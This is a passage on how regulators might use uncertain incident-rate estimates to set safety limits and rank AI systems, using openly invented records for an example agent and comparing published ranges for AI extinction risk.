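A safety limit leaves less room for error, because a regulator may have to allow or forbid a system before there are any claims. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) notes that many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If a regulator applied the same limit to severe incidents at a single installation, a constant rate of about 0.021 per system-year would reach it.

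The invented agent's mean rate of 0.017 is below that limit, but its 90% interval runs from 0.003 to 0.040, and the true rate has a 28% probability of being above 0.021. The regulator therefore has to decide who bears the uncertainty. The agent passes today if only its mean rate must be below the limit. If the top of its interval must be below the limit, it needs about 125 clean system-years in total and has only 20. The decision also depends on how many installations the regulator considers. One installation has about an 8% chance of a severe incident in five years, while 100 installations have a 96% chance of at least one between them.

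The agent would easily pass either test if the reference class were based on maturity, so the regulator should set the attributes and the method in advance. For extinction, Freitas-Groff's range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 contains almost any limit a regulator might choose, so a pass or a fail would depend on little more than the choice of analogy.

Rankings need the least precision, because errors that affect all the systems equally do not change the order. The invented records contain only eight incidents, so both groups' rates are very uncertain. But if each group has a single rate, the probability that S4 to S6 have a higher rate of severe incidents per system-year than S1 to S3 is over 99.9%. An inspector with limited time can safely start with S4 to S6. The records are not enough to rank the systems within that group, because the probability that S5 has a higher rate than S6 is only 67%.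 A ranking can still put systems in the wrong order if incidents are reported more fully for some systems than for others.

Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction from AI range widely, from 0.03% to 4%, but all are higher than his averages for asteroids, supernovae and the other alleged threats, which are at most 0.005%. AI ranks higher only because he also compared it with intelligent species, threatening inventions and defective products, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reject those comparisons.
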